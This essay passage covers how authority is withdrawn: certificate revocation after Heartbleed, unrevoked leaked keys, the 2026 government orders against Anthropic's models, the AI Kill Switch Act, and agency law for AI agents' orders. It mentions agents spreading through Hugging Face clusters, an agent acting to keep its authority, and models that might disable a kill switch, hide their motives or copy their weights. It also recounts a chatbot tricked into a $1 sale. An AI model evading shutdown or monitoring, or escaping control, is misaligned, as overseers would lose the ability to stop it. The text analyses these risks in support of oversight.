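Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in April 2014 in software that a large share of websites used, let anyone read parts of a server's memory, possibly including its private key. Every affected site needed to repair the software, obtain a certificate for a new key and revoke the old certificate, which gave researchers an unusual chance to measure how people revoke. Liang Zhang and colleagues found that three weeks later, sites had not replaced 73% of the vulnerable certificates and had not revoked 87% of them. Zakir Durumeric and colleagues, who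 began scanning two days after the announcement and so missed the quickest sites, found that only 10% of vulnerable popular sites replaced their certificates within a month. Of the sites that did, 14% kept the same private key, so the new certificate did not protect them if that key had been stolen.

Heartbleed was headline news, so most of this delay probably came after people knew about the problem. Zhang and colleagues also found that revocations dropped sharply at weekends, even just after the announcement. Intruders can act at any time, and the agents at Hugging Face spread through its clusters over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day.

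Revoking a stolen certificate did little, because for most people it went on working until it expired. In 2015 Yabing Liu and colleagues used 74 scans of the internet and found that 8% of the unexpired certificates that servers were still presenting had been revoked. They also tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system, and found that many desktop browsers often failed to check whether a certificate had been revoked and that no mobile browser ever checked. Chrome's built-in list of revoked certificates covered 0.35% of all revocations.

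Browsers have improved unevenly since then. In 2025 Firefox began to distribute a compressed record of nearly every revocation, which requires each user to download about 300 kilobytes a day. Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, shut down its online status checks that August, partly to protect people's privacy.

The industry is now relying more on expiry. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to shorten the maximum lifetime of website certificates in steps. If a thief takes a key at a random point in a certificate's life and revocation fails completely, the key remains useful for half that lifetime on average:

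| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Average time left to a thief |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 398 days | 199 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |

Shorter certificate lifetimes also help when nobody has stolen a key. In 2023, Zane Ma and colleagues looked for cases where someone other than a website's current owner still held a working key for it, for example because the domain name had been sold. They found more than 15,000 newly affected names a day, and estimated that a 90-day limit would reduce this exposure by 75%.

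Expiry may not stop misuse quickly. An agent that acts once a second can take about two million actions in 23.5 days. Let's Encrypt offers certificates that last about six days, but renewing them by hand is impractical, so each website needs a program with authority to obtain new ones. An intruder who controls that program can also renew the certificate.

### Leaked keys that nobody cancels

Programmers often publish passwords and keys by accident when they share code. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding such leaks, counted almost 29 million new ones on the public part of GitHub in 2025. It also retested keys leaked in 2022 that it had confirmed as valid. According to its 2026 report, 64% still worked four years later, compared with 70% in the previous year's report.

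People often don't revoke a leaked key promptly, even after being told about it. In an earlier report, GitGuardian found that more than 90% of valid keys still worked five days after it emailed the people who had published them. Some of those people may have taken the email for spam, and some keys may open only test systems with nothing of value. Thieves are much quicker. In 2023, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks watched a criminal group start using Amazon keys within five minutes of their appearance on GitHub.

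Part of the explanation is that deleting a key from a file seems to fix the problem. The key remains in the file's history and in any copies, and it still works because only the service that issued it can cancel it. The never-expiring keys that Arrakis found on forgotten agents would also keep working for as long as the agents' owners do nothing.

### The order that removed two models in hours

Governments and companies can also decide to withdraw authority. Two cases from 2026 involving the US government and Anthropic show how much the speed of withdrawal can vary.

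On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for selected partners. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the models as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Fortune (2026) reported that both were disabled late that evening, so the withdrawal took less than seven hours.

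The revocation took effect this quickly because the models ran on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. Every request had to go through those computers, much as a centrally checked token has to go through the login server. If Anthropic had let people download Fable 5, there would have been thousands of copies it couldn't control.

The withdrawal was also much broader than the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time. A revocation can only be as selective as the records it relies on, as in the case of the bank with the stolen signing key.

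The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complied at once, but objected that weaker models could find the same software flaws and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The controls ended on 30 June and access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

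Stopping a model does not revoke the permissions of the agents that run on it. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, so a company whose invoice agent ran on Fable 5 could have switched the agent to one of them that evening. The agent would have kept its bank token, limits and file access, and any program it had written and scheduled would have kept running.

### The designation that took seven months

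The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in late February 2026. Anthropic had insisted on contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted the models available for all lawful purposes. The department took until about the start of October to stop using Claude.

By then, Claude was part of systems that other companies had built. The best known was Maven, a platform run by the software company Palantir, through which the military used Claude to analyse intelligence, according to a BBC report carried in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The department had planned to finish removing Claude by the end of August. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

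On 10 September, Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved months earlier. He called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. He also said that military users preferred some of the replacements. He had a clear interest in saying so, but if he was right, the work of switching held the department back more than any special quality of Claude did.

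The courts moved even more slowly. A federal appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The department had almost finished by then, so a ruling for Anthropic would have come too late to prevent most of the loss.

The department could have switched Claude off in February if it had been willing to work without it. It had declared Claude's supplier a security risk, but kept using Claude for months because its staff needed a tool until the replacements were ready.

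### How much suspicion it takes to stop an agent

A simple calculation shows why dependence makes a principal hesitate. Suppose p is the probability that an agent is really doing harm, H is the daily loss if it is, and c is the daily cost of managing without it. Stopping the agent at once is worthwhile if

p × H > c, or p > c / H

A dishonest invoice agent could lose the furniture maker €50,000 a day, the daily limit on its payments. If the company has dismissed its clerks, a day without the agent costs €4,000 in late fees and delayed deliveries, so the director should stop it only if she thinks there is at least an 8% chance that something is wrong. If a clerk can still take over for an extra €500 a day, a 1% chance is enough.

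The dependent company will therefore spend longer gathering evidence, which delays its decision. An agent that wanted to keep its authority could also behave eight times as suspiciously before stopping it became rational. Both effects can occur even when everyone is careful. The company can reduce them by keeping the cost of a stoppage low, for example by having a clerk process the invoices one day a month. The Pentagon addresses the problem by buying from several suppliers.

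### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to give the US government a dedicated power to stop AI systems. According to the press release, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the Commerce Department had to awkwardly use an export law against Anthropic's models.

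The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop their systems, cut off users and suspend particular accounts. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

The bill affects each part of revocation lag. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. After consulting the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence, the Department of Homeland Security could then order a response in proportion to the danger, up to a shutdown. The company could petition within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not reply within five days, the petition would fail, but the company could still go to court. Defying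 an order could cost $20 million a day. The department would have to weigh the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. It could also consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent work to a backup system, which would lower c in the calculation above.

The bill would allow an emergency order after four kinds of event: interference with a shutdown, unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, concealment from a monitoring system, and loss of control. A report that somebody has found a way around a model's safeguards is not one of these, so the bill would probably not have applied to Fable 5 in June.

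It is also doubtful whether the bill would apply to the Hugging Face intrusion. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes structured testing and covers systems that a company offers to others, whereas the intrusion began in a test and involved an unreleased model. Supporters could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, one type of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. They would find it harder to answer the objection that the model was unreleased.

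Semafor raises a more basic doubt, that a capable model might disable the switch, hide its motives or copy itself elsewhere. The bill counts it as a loss of control if a system gains unauthorised access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the model). But an order to the developer cannot stop a copy on someone else's computers.

In late November the bill was still in the House Committee on Homeland Security. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as chair of their caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If it doesn't, he will have to introduce the bill again in January.

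### Faster than seizing property, slower than an agent

Delegated authority can disappear faster than property, even on a very large scale. The Commerce Department ended the use of two models in one evening, without a court hearing, while Anthropic kept its computers, its money and the models.

An agent can still do its damage within seconds. If the furniture maker's invoice agent made one maximum payment a second, it would reach its daily limit in ten seconds. Cancelling the token after one minute would be a very fast response, but it wouldn't prevent any of that day's losses. Faster cancellation can't solve this, because somebody has to notice the first bad payment before deciding to cancel the token.

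Delaying the agent's actions works better. Suppose the bank holds every payment to a new recipient for 24 hours and returns the money if the company objects. Honest new suppliers would wait a day longer for their money. The thief who stole the help-desk agent's token lost the use of it after 5 hours and 20 minutes, so the company could still have stopped any payment to a new recipient made with it. The thief could use the account called "backup-sync" for another nine days, and payments made through it in the first eight would have gone through.

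## When an AI agent's commitments bind the organisation behind it

A company may still owe what its AI agent promised, even after cancelling the agent's access token. If the agent ordered timber and a court enforces the purchase, the seller can collect from the company's ordinary funds, whatever permissions the agent had. Few laws deal specifically with AI agents, so judges and scholars mostly start from the rules for human agents.

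### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

In the US, those rules come mainly from court decisions. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006) summarises them, and courts often follow it, although it isn't law. It describes three main ways one person's act can bind another.

Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the act done. A bookkeeper has actual authority to pay the electricity bill if her director has told her to pay it.

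Under section 2.03, an agent has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. Limits that the principal set in private don't matter if the outsider had no way to know about them. The agent's claims about itself don't matter either. A man who phones a timber merchant and claims to be a builder's head of purchasing can't bind the builder by that claim alone. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for federal juries, states that apparent authority can never arise solely from the acts of the supposed agent.

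The principal's conduct can be ordinary, such as giving someone a job title or paying for earlier orders without complaint. Barnes (2021) quotes Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, who observed in 1891 that employing an agent naturally leads the public to assume the agent has certain powers.

Ratification, the subject of section 4.01, is approval after the fact. DeMott's *Ratification* explains that it binds the principal as if the agent had held actual authority. A principal can ratify in words or by conduct, for example by using the goods the agent ordered. The principal generally has to know the important facts, and can't keep the goods while rejecting the price.

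### A $40,000 order

Suppose the building-materials wholesaler lets an AI agent order stock and tells it to spend at most $5,000 per order. The company doesn't tell its suppliers about this limit or build it into its ordering software. The agent then agrees by email to buy $40,000 of plywood.

If the agent were a human purchasing clerk, it would have no actual authority for this order, because its instructions ruled it out. Whether it had apparent authority would depend on what the wholesaler had shown the supplier:

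| What the supplier could see | Why it matters | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The order came from the company's purchasing address | The company supplied the address and the role, and buyers often place orders of this size | Probably binding, though less certainly for a first order |
| The company had paid for six similar orders | The supplier could take the payments as approval | Almost certainly binding |
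| The company's order forms stated that a manager must sign anything above $5,000 | The supplier knew the limit or should have known it | Probably not binding |
| The price was $40,000 for plywood that normally costs $400 | A reasonable supplier would suspect a mistake | Probably not binding |

A company can accidentally create the six similar orders in the second row. The agent may have exceeded its limit six times while the accounts staff paid each bill because the goods had arrived. Those payments would also weaken a published limit, since the supplier could argue that the company had stopped applying it.

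The wholesaler may owe less than $40,000 on an enforceable order if it refuses the plywood. US sales law usually gives the supplier the difference between the agreed price and the market price, plus some expenses. If the plywood would sell for $34,000 elsewhere, the difference is $6,000. In some cases the supplier can claim its lost profit instead.

The wholesaler could also lose a good defence by ratifying the order. If a manager learns of the order, lets the plywood into the warehouse and sells it to builders, she has almost certainly approved the purchase. The outcome is less clear if she clicks "approve" on a weekly summary that omits the price. She didn't know the price, which is an important fact, but a court may find that she took that risk by choosing not to look.

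### Authority that outlasts its withdrawal

Under section 3.11, ending an agent's actual authority doesn't by itself end its apparent authority. Apparent authority lasts until the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority.

Suppose the wholesaler let its agent place orders of up to $50,000, paid for several, and cut the limit to $5,000 on 1 March. The new limit applies to the agent as soon as the wholesaler tells it. A supplier that has not been told about the change can reasonably accept another $40,000 order on 2 March. The same supplier would have a weaker case after three years without any orders, but the Restatement doesn't set a specific period.

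A wholesaler that withdraws its AI agent's authority to place orders can avoid much of the risk of being bound by later ones if it closes every account the agent can order from. The risk remains if it changes only the agent's instructions, or overlooks an order the agent has scheduled for the following week. The wholesaler therefore also has to tell its suppliers that the agent's authority has ended. If it emails its forty current suppliers but forgets a former one, that supplier may still be able to rely on earlier signs that the agent had authority.

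A company can also be liable for staying silent. Under section 2.05, if it knows that a supplier wrongly believes the agent has authority and may act on that belief, it must take reasonable steps to correct the mistake. Otherwise it may have to compensate a supplier that has, for example, already cut the plywood to size.

### Why a program is not an agent in law

These rules don't strictly apply to an AI agent, because the Restatement defines an agent as a person who agrees to act for another. A machine or computer program cannot be an agent, according to Kleinberger (2011). The Restatement's official commentary treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. Section 2.01 would be hard to apply in any case, since it depends on what the agent reasonably believes.

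If the program is only a tool, the plywood order is the wholesaler's own message, and the dispute is about mistake instead of authority. US contract law usually lets a company get out of a contract because of its own serious mistake only if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The results are much the same as those in the table. The supplier had reason to know of a mistake if the price was absurd or the order form stated a limit, but not if the order looked normal.

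The two approaches can give different answers when the company has done nothing to make an agent look authorised. Suppose the wholesaler uses another AI agent only for market research, and that agent opens its own webmail account and orders plywood in the company's name. Under agency law, the supplier can't point to anything the company did, so the order probably isn't binding. On the simplest version of the tool approach, the order counts as the company's own because the company's tool placed it.

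Treating an AI agent as a tool leaves one fewer party to sue. A human agent who exceeds her authority breaches a duty to her principal, and if the principal isn't bound by the contract, the other party can usually claim against the agent instead. An AI agent can't be sued and has no money, so the loss falls on the organisation using it or the other party, unless one of them has a claim against the developer.

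### Statutes for automated contracts

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a US model statute, addressed part of this problem before language models existed. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act calls a program that acts without human review an "electronic agent", but this doesn't make the program an agent in the Restatement's sense.

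Section 14 contains three rules. The first, as worded in the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), lets two programs form a contract even if nobody knew of or reviewed what they did. The second lets a program and a person form one. The third, as it appears in section 24-71.3-114 of the Colorado Revised Statutes, leaves the contract's terms to the ordinary law that applies to it. The wholesaler therefore can't escape the order merely because no employee read it, but section 14 doesn't settle whether the $5,000 limit matters.

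Section 10 protects an individual who makes a slip while dealing with a company's program, such as ordering 100 sheets instead of 10, if the program gave no chance to correct it. A company whose own program makes the slip has to rely on the general law of mistake instead.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has legal force only where a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system to carry it out, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected result does not by itself prevent attribution. The guide describes automated systems as tools with no will of their own and lists factors that may identify the responsible person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

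The words "for that purpose" could help the wholesaler with its market-research agent, which it never used for buying, but not with its purchasing agent. The guide also leaves in place agency law and any claim the wholesaler has against the system's supplier.

Article 8, which countries may leave out, can prevent the other party from relying on a system's unexpected action. It applies only if the company behind the system could not reasonably have expected the action, and the other party knew or should have known that the company didn't expect it. The absurd price probably meets both conditions. The ordinary $40,000 order fails the second, because the supplier had no reason to suspect anything. It may also fail the first, since a company that relies on a language model to stay within a limit can reasonably expect the model to exceed it sometimes. As AI errors become better known, companies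 may find it harder to argue that a particular error was unexpected.

Companies can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing in advance on when an order is binding. For example, they could require a manager's signature for orders above $5,000. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for businesses, though the European Law Institute had not approved them when the draft appeared in May.

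### The airline's chatbot

The best-known decision about a company's chatbot does not rely on agency or contract law. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt looked up bereavement fares on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused.

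In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

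Rivers then applied the law of negligent misrepresentation. A claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it negligently gave false or misleading information, and that the claimant reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the trip would have cost at the bereavement fare.

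The award gave Moffatt what the chatbot had offered, although Rivers never decided whether the chatbot had authority to offer it. In another negligence case, a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might defeat the claim by showing that it took reasonable care, even if a claim based on apparent authority would have succeeded.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a weak precedent because it doesn't bind other courts and the airline did not produce the contract terms it relied on. The law professor Steve Hedley described it as a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially, though he expected many similar cases (Hedley 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*).

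### When two programs trade with each other

A case from Singapore shows how hard it can be to undo a bargain that no person saw. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own trading program placed most of the orders there. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which stopped placing new orders to trade ether and bitcoin. As the existing orders ran out, the exchange's software wrongly classed two customers as unable to cover their loans and began to buy ether for them at any price.

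B2C2, a trading company, had programmed its software to offer ether at 10 bitcoin whenever it had too little market data to calculate a price. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, the software sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued, relying on a term that made completed orders irreversible.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal rejected Quoine's main defence, that the trades were the result of a mistake, by four votes to one. Because B2C2's program was deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, the majority decided what B2C2 knew by looking at what its programmer knew, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. The defence could succeed only if he knew, or had reason to know, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the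 offer, and meant to take advantage of such a mistake. The trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to keep the program running.

The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, argued that this test left out the circumstances of the actual trades. Any human trader who saw them would have recognised a fundamental mistake, and B2C2 itself emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major" database breakdown. In his view, a court could set the trades aside because Quoine could easily correct the mistake and nobody else had yet acquired an interest in the money.

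The decision makes the last row of the plywood table less certain if the supplier also uses an AI agent, because no person sees the absurd price before the two programs form the contract. The majority's test is also hard to apply to a language model, since no programmer chose the price it will offer. But the majority made clear that a company can't exploit a mistake it discovers later. If the supplier's staff noticed that the wholesaler's agent accepted any price and left their own agent running to take advantage, a court could use that knowledge against the supplier.

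### Decisions and laws of 2025 and 2026

California has since ruled out a defence much like Air Canada's. Under a 2025 statute that took effect in January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue as a defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue, for example, that the harm was unforeseeable or that the claimant was partly to blame.

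A Chinese court was less willing to hold a company to its AI system's words. 黎 (2026), in *AI宣称说错就赔10万元，有人当真索赔近万元*, describes a user, Liang, who asked a chatbot about university admissions in June 2025. The chatbot gave him false information about a campus, promised 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court held that an AI system can't make a legally binding declaration, and that in these circumstances its promise wasn't the company's declaration either. The court also found that the company wasn't at fault, because it had prominently warned users about the service's limits and taken basic steps to make it reliable.

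The results for Moffatt and Liang differ partly because Air Canada put its chatbot on its own website to answer questions about its own fares, while the Chinese company offered a general-purpose chatbot and had done nothing to suggest it would pay for wrong answers. In another Chinese incident, in May 2026, an AI app told a customer that it had reserved a restaurant table. The restaurant didn't accept bookings through the app, according to Zhang Shoukun in *Legal Daily* (2026), and the app had no means of contacting it. A claim against the restaurant based on apparent authority would fail because the customer's belief came only from the app.

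In August 2026 a US appeals court took a similar view of AI agents in a case about computer access rather than contracts. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose AI agent shops on Amazon for its users, under laws against unauthorised access. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court threw out a preliminary order against Perplexity because the user, not Perplexity, had probably "accessed" Amazon's computers. The court called the agent "a tool, not a person" (Ballard Spahr, 2026). If courts reason the same way about contracts, developers may be safer, but companies that use their agents will find it harder to disown orders the agents place.

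In October 2026, Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* reviewed four recent cases from China, Germany and the US and concluded that courts increasingly expect AI providers to manage the risk of false output. Liang's case fits this conclusion even though the company won, because it won by showing what precautions it had taken. None of these decisions settles whether a company must honour an order its AI agent placed in breach of a private limit.

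### Who should bear the cost of an agent's errors

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that AI systems lack intentions, so companies could use them to avoid liability under any rule that depends on intention. They want courts to judge the use of AI by objective standards, such as reasonable care, so that a company doesn't owe others less care because it replaced a human agent with an AI one. Their main examples are defamation and copyright, but the argument extends to contracts. If a clerk's $40,000 order would bind a wholesaler, the same order should bind it when placed by the software that replaced her.

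Samir Chopra and Laurence White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), propose applying agency law directly to programs. This could protect both the companies that use the programs and the outsiders who deal with them. A wholesaler would have to honour orders within its purchasing agent's apparent authority, but not orders placed by a market-research agent that it had never presented as a buyer.

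The best argument against binding companies to every error their AI agents make is that the other party can sometimes prevent the loss more cheaply. Suppose the wholesaler's agent places 2,000 orders a year. Building the $5,000 limit into the ordering software costs $3,000 once, while having suppliers confirm every order by phone at $10 a call costs $20,000 a year, so the wholesaler should bear the loss from an order that looks normal. But if the price is a hundred times too high, the supplier can notice the error just by reading the order, and should bear the loss instead.

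Strict enforcement would also reward people who trick AI agents. In 2023 a visitor to a California car dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1 and to call the offer legally binding. The dealer didn't honour it, and a court would probably not have forced it to, because the visitor plainly knew that the dealer hadn't agreed to the sale. If courts enforced such bargains, companies could withdraw useful services or charge honest customers for the losses.

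Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that AI agents harm outsiders. If negligence were the only basis for liability, a supplier could lose money because of a wholesaler's AI agent and have no claim, since the wholesaler had taken every sensible precaution. Apparent authority works better for contracts because it depends on what the supplier could reasonably believe about the agent's authority, not on how carefully the wholesaler tested the agent.

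### Commitments beyond the internal limit

If courts apply apparent authority or something like it, an agent can commit its principal to more than the principal allowed. Suppose the wholesaler's agent orders $40,000 of goods from each of forty suppliers on the same day. The orders total $1.6 million, but each supplier sees only its own, which looks ordinary. If the agent had kept to its limit, the forty orders would have totalled at most $200,000.

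The rule is much less helpful to an agent that is trying to divert money to an accomplice. A seller who knows that the agent is exceeding its limit can't reasonably believe that it has authority, and so can't enforce the order. But the wholesaler would have difficulty proving what the seller knew.

The rule also has little force against the US government. In a 1947 case about crop insurance, the Supreme Court held that people who deal with the government take the risk that an official has exceeded her actual authority. A contractor that accepted an order from a federal agency's AI agent would therefore have to find out what the agency had authorised.

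Companies that can't rely on private limits on their agents have good reason to enforce those limits in software and tell suppliers about them. A supplier that has to wait for a manager's signature will ship more slowly, however, so some companies may prefer to accept the occasional bad order. Signed mandates like those in AP2 could reduce the delay by letting a supplier's software check an agent's limit immediately. A supplier that ignored such a limit would then struggle to convince a court that it reasonably believed the agent had authority.
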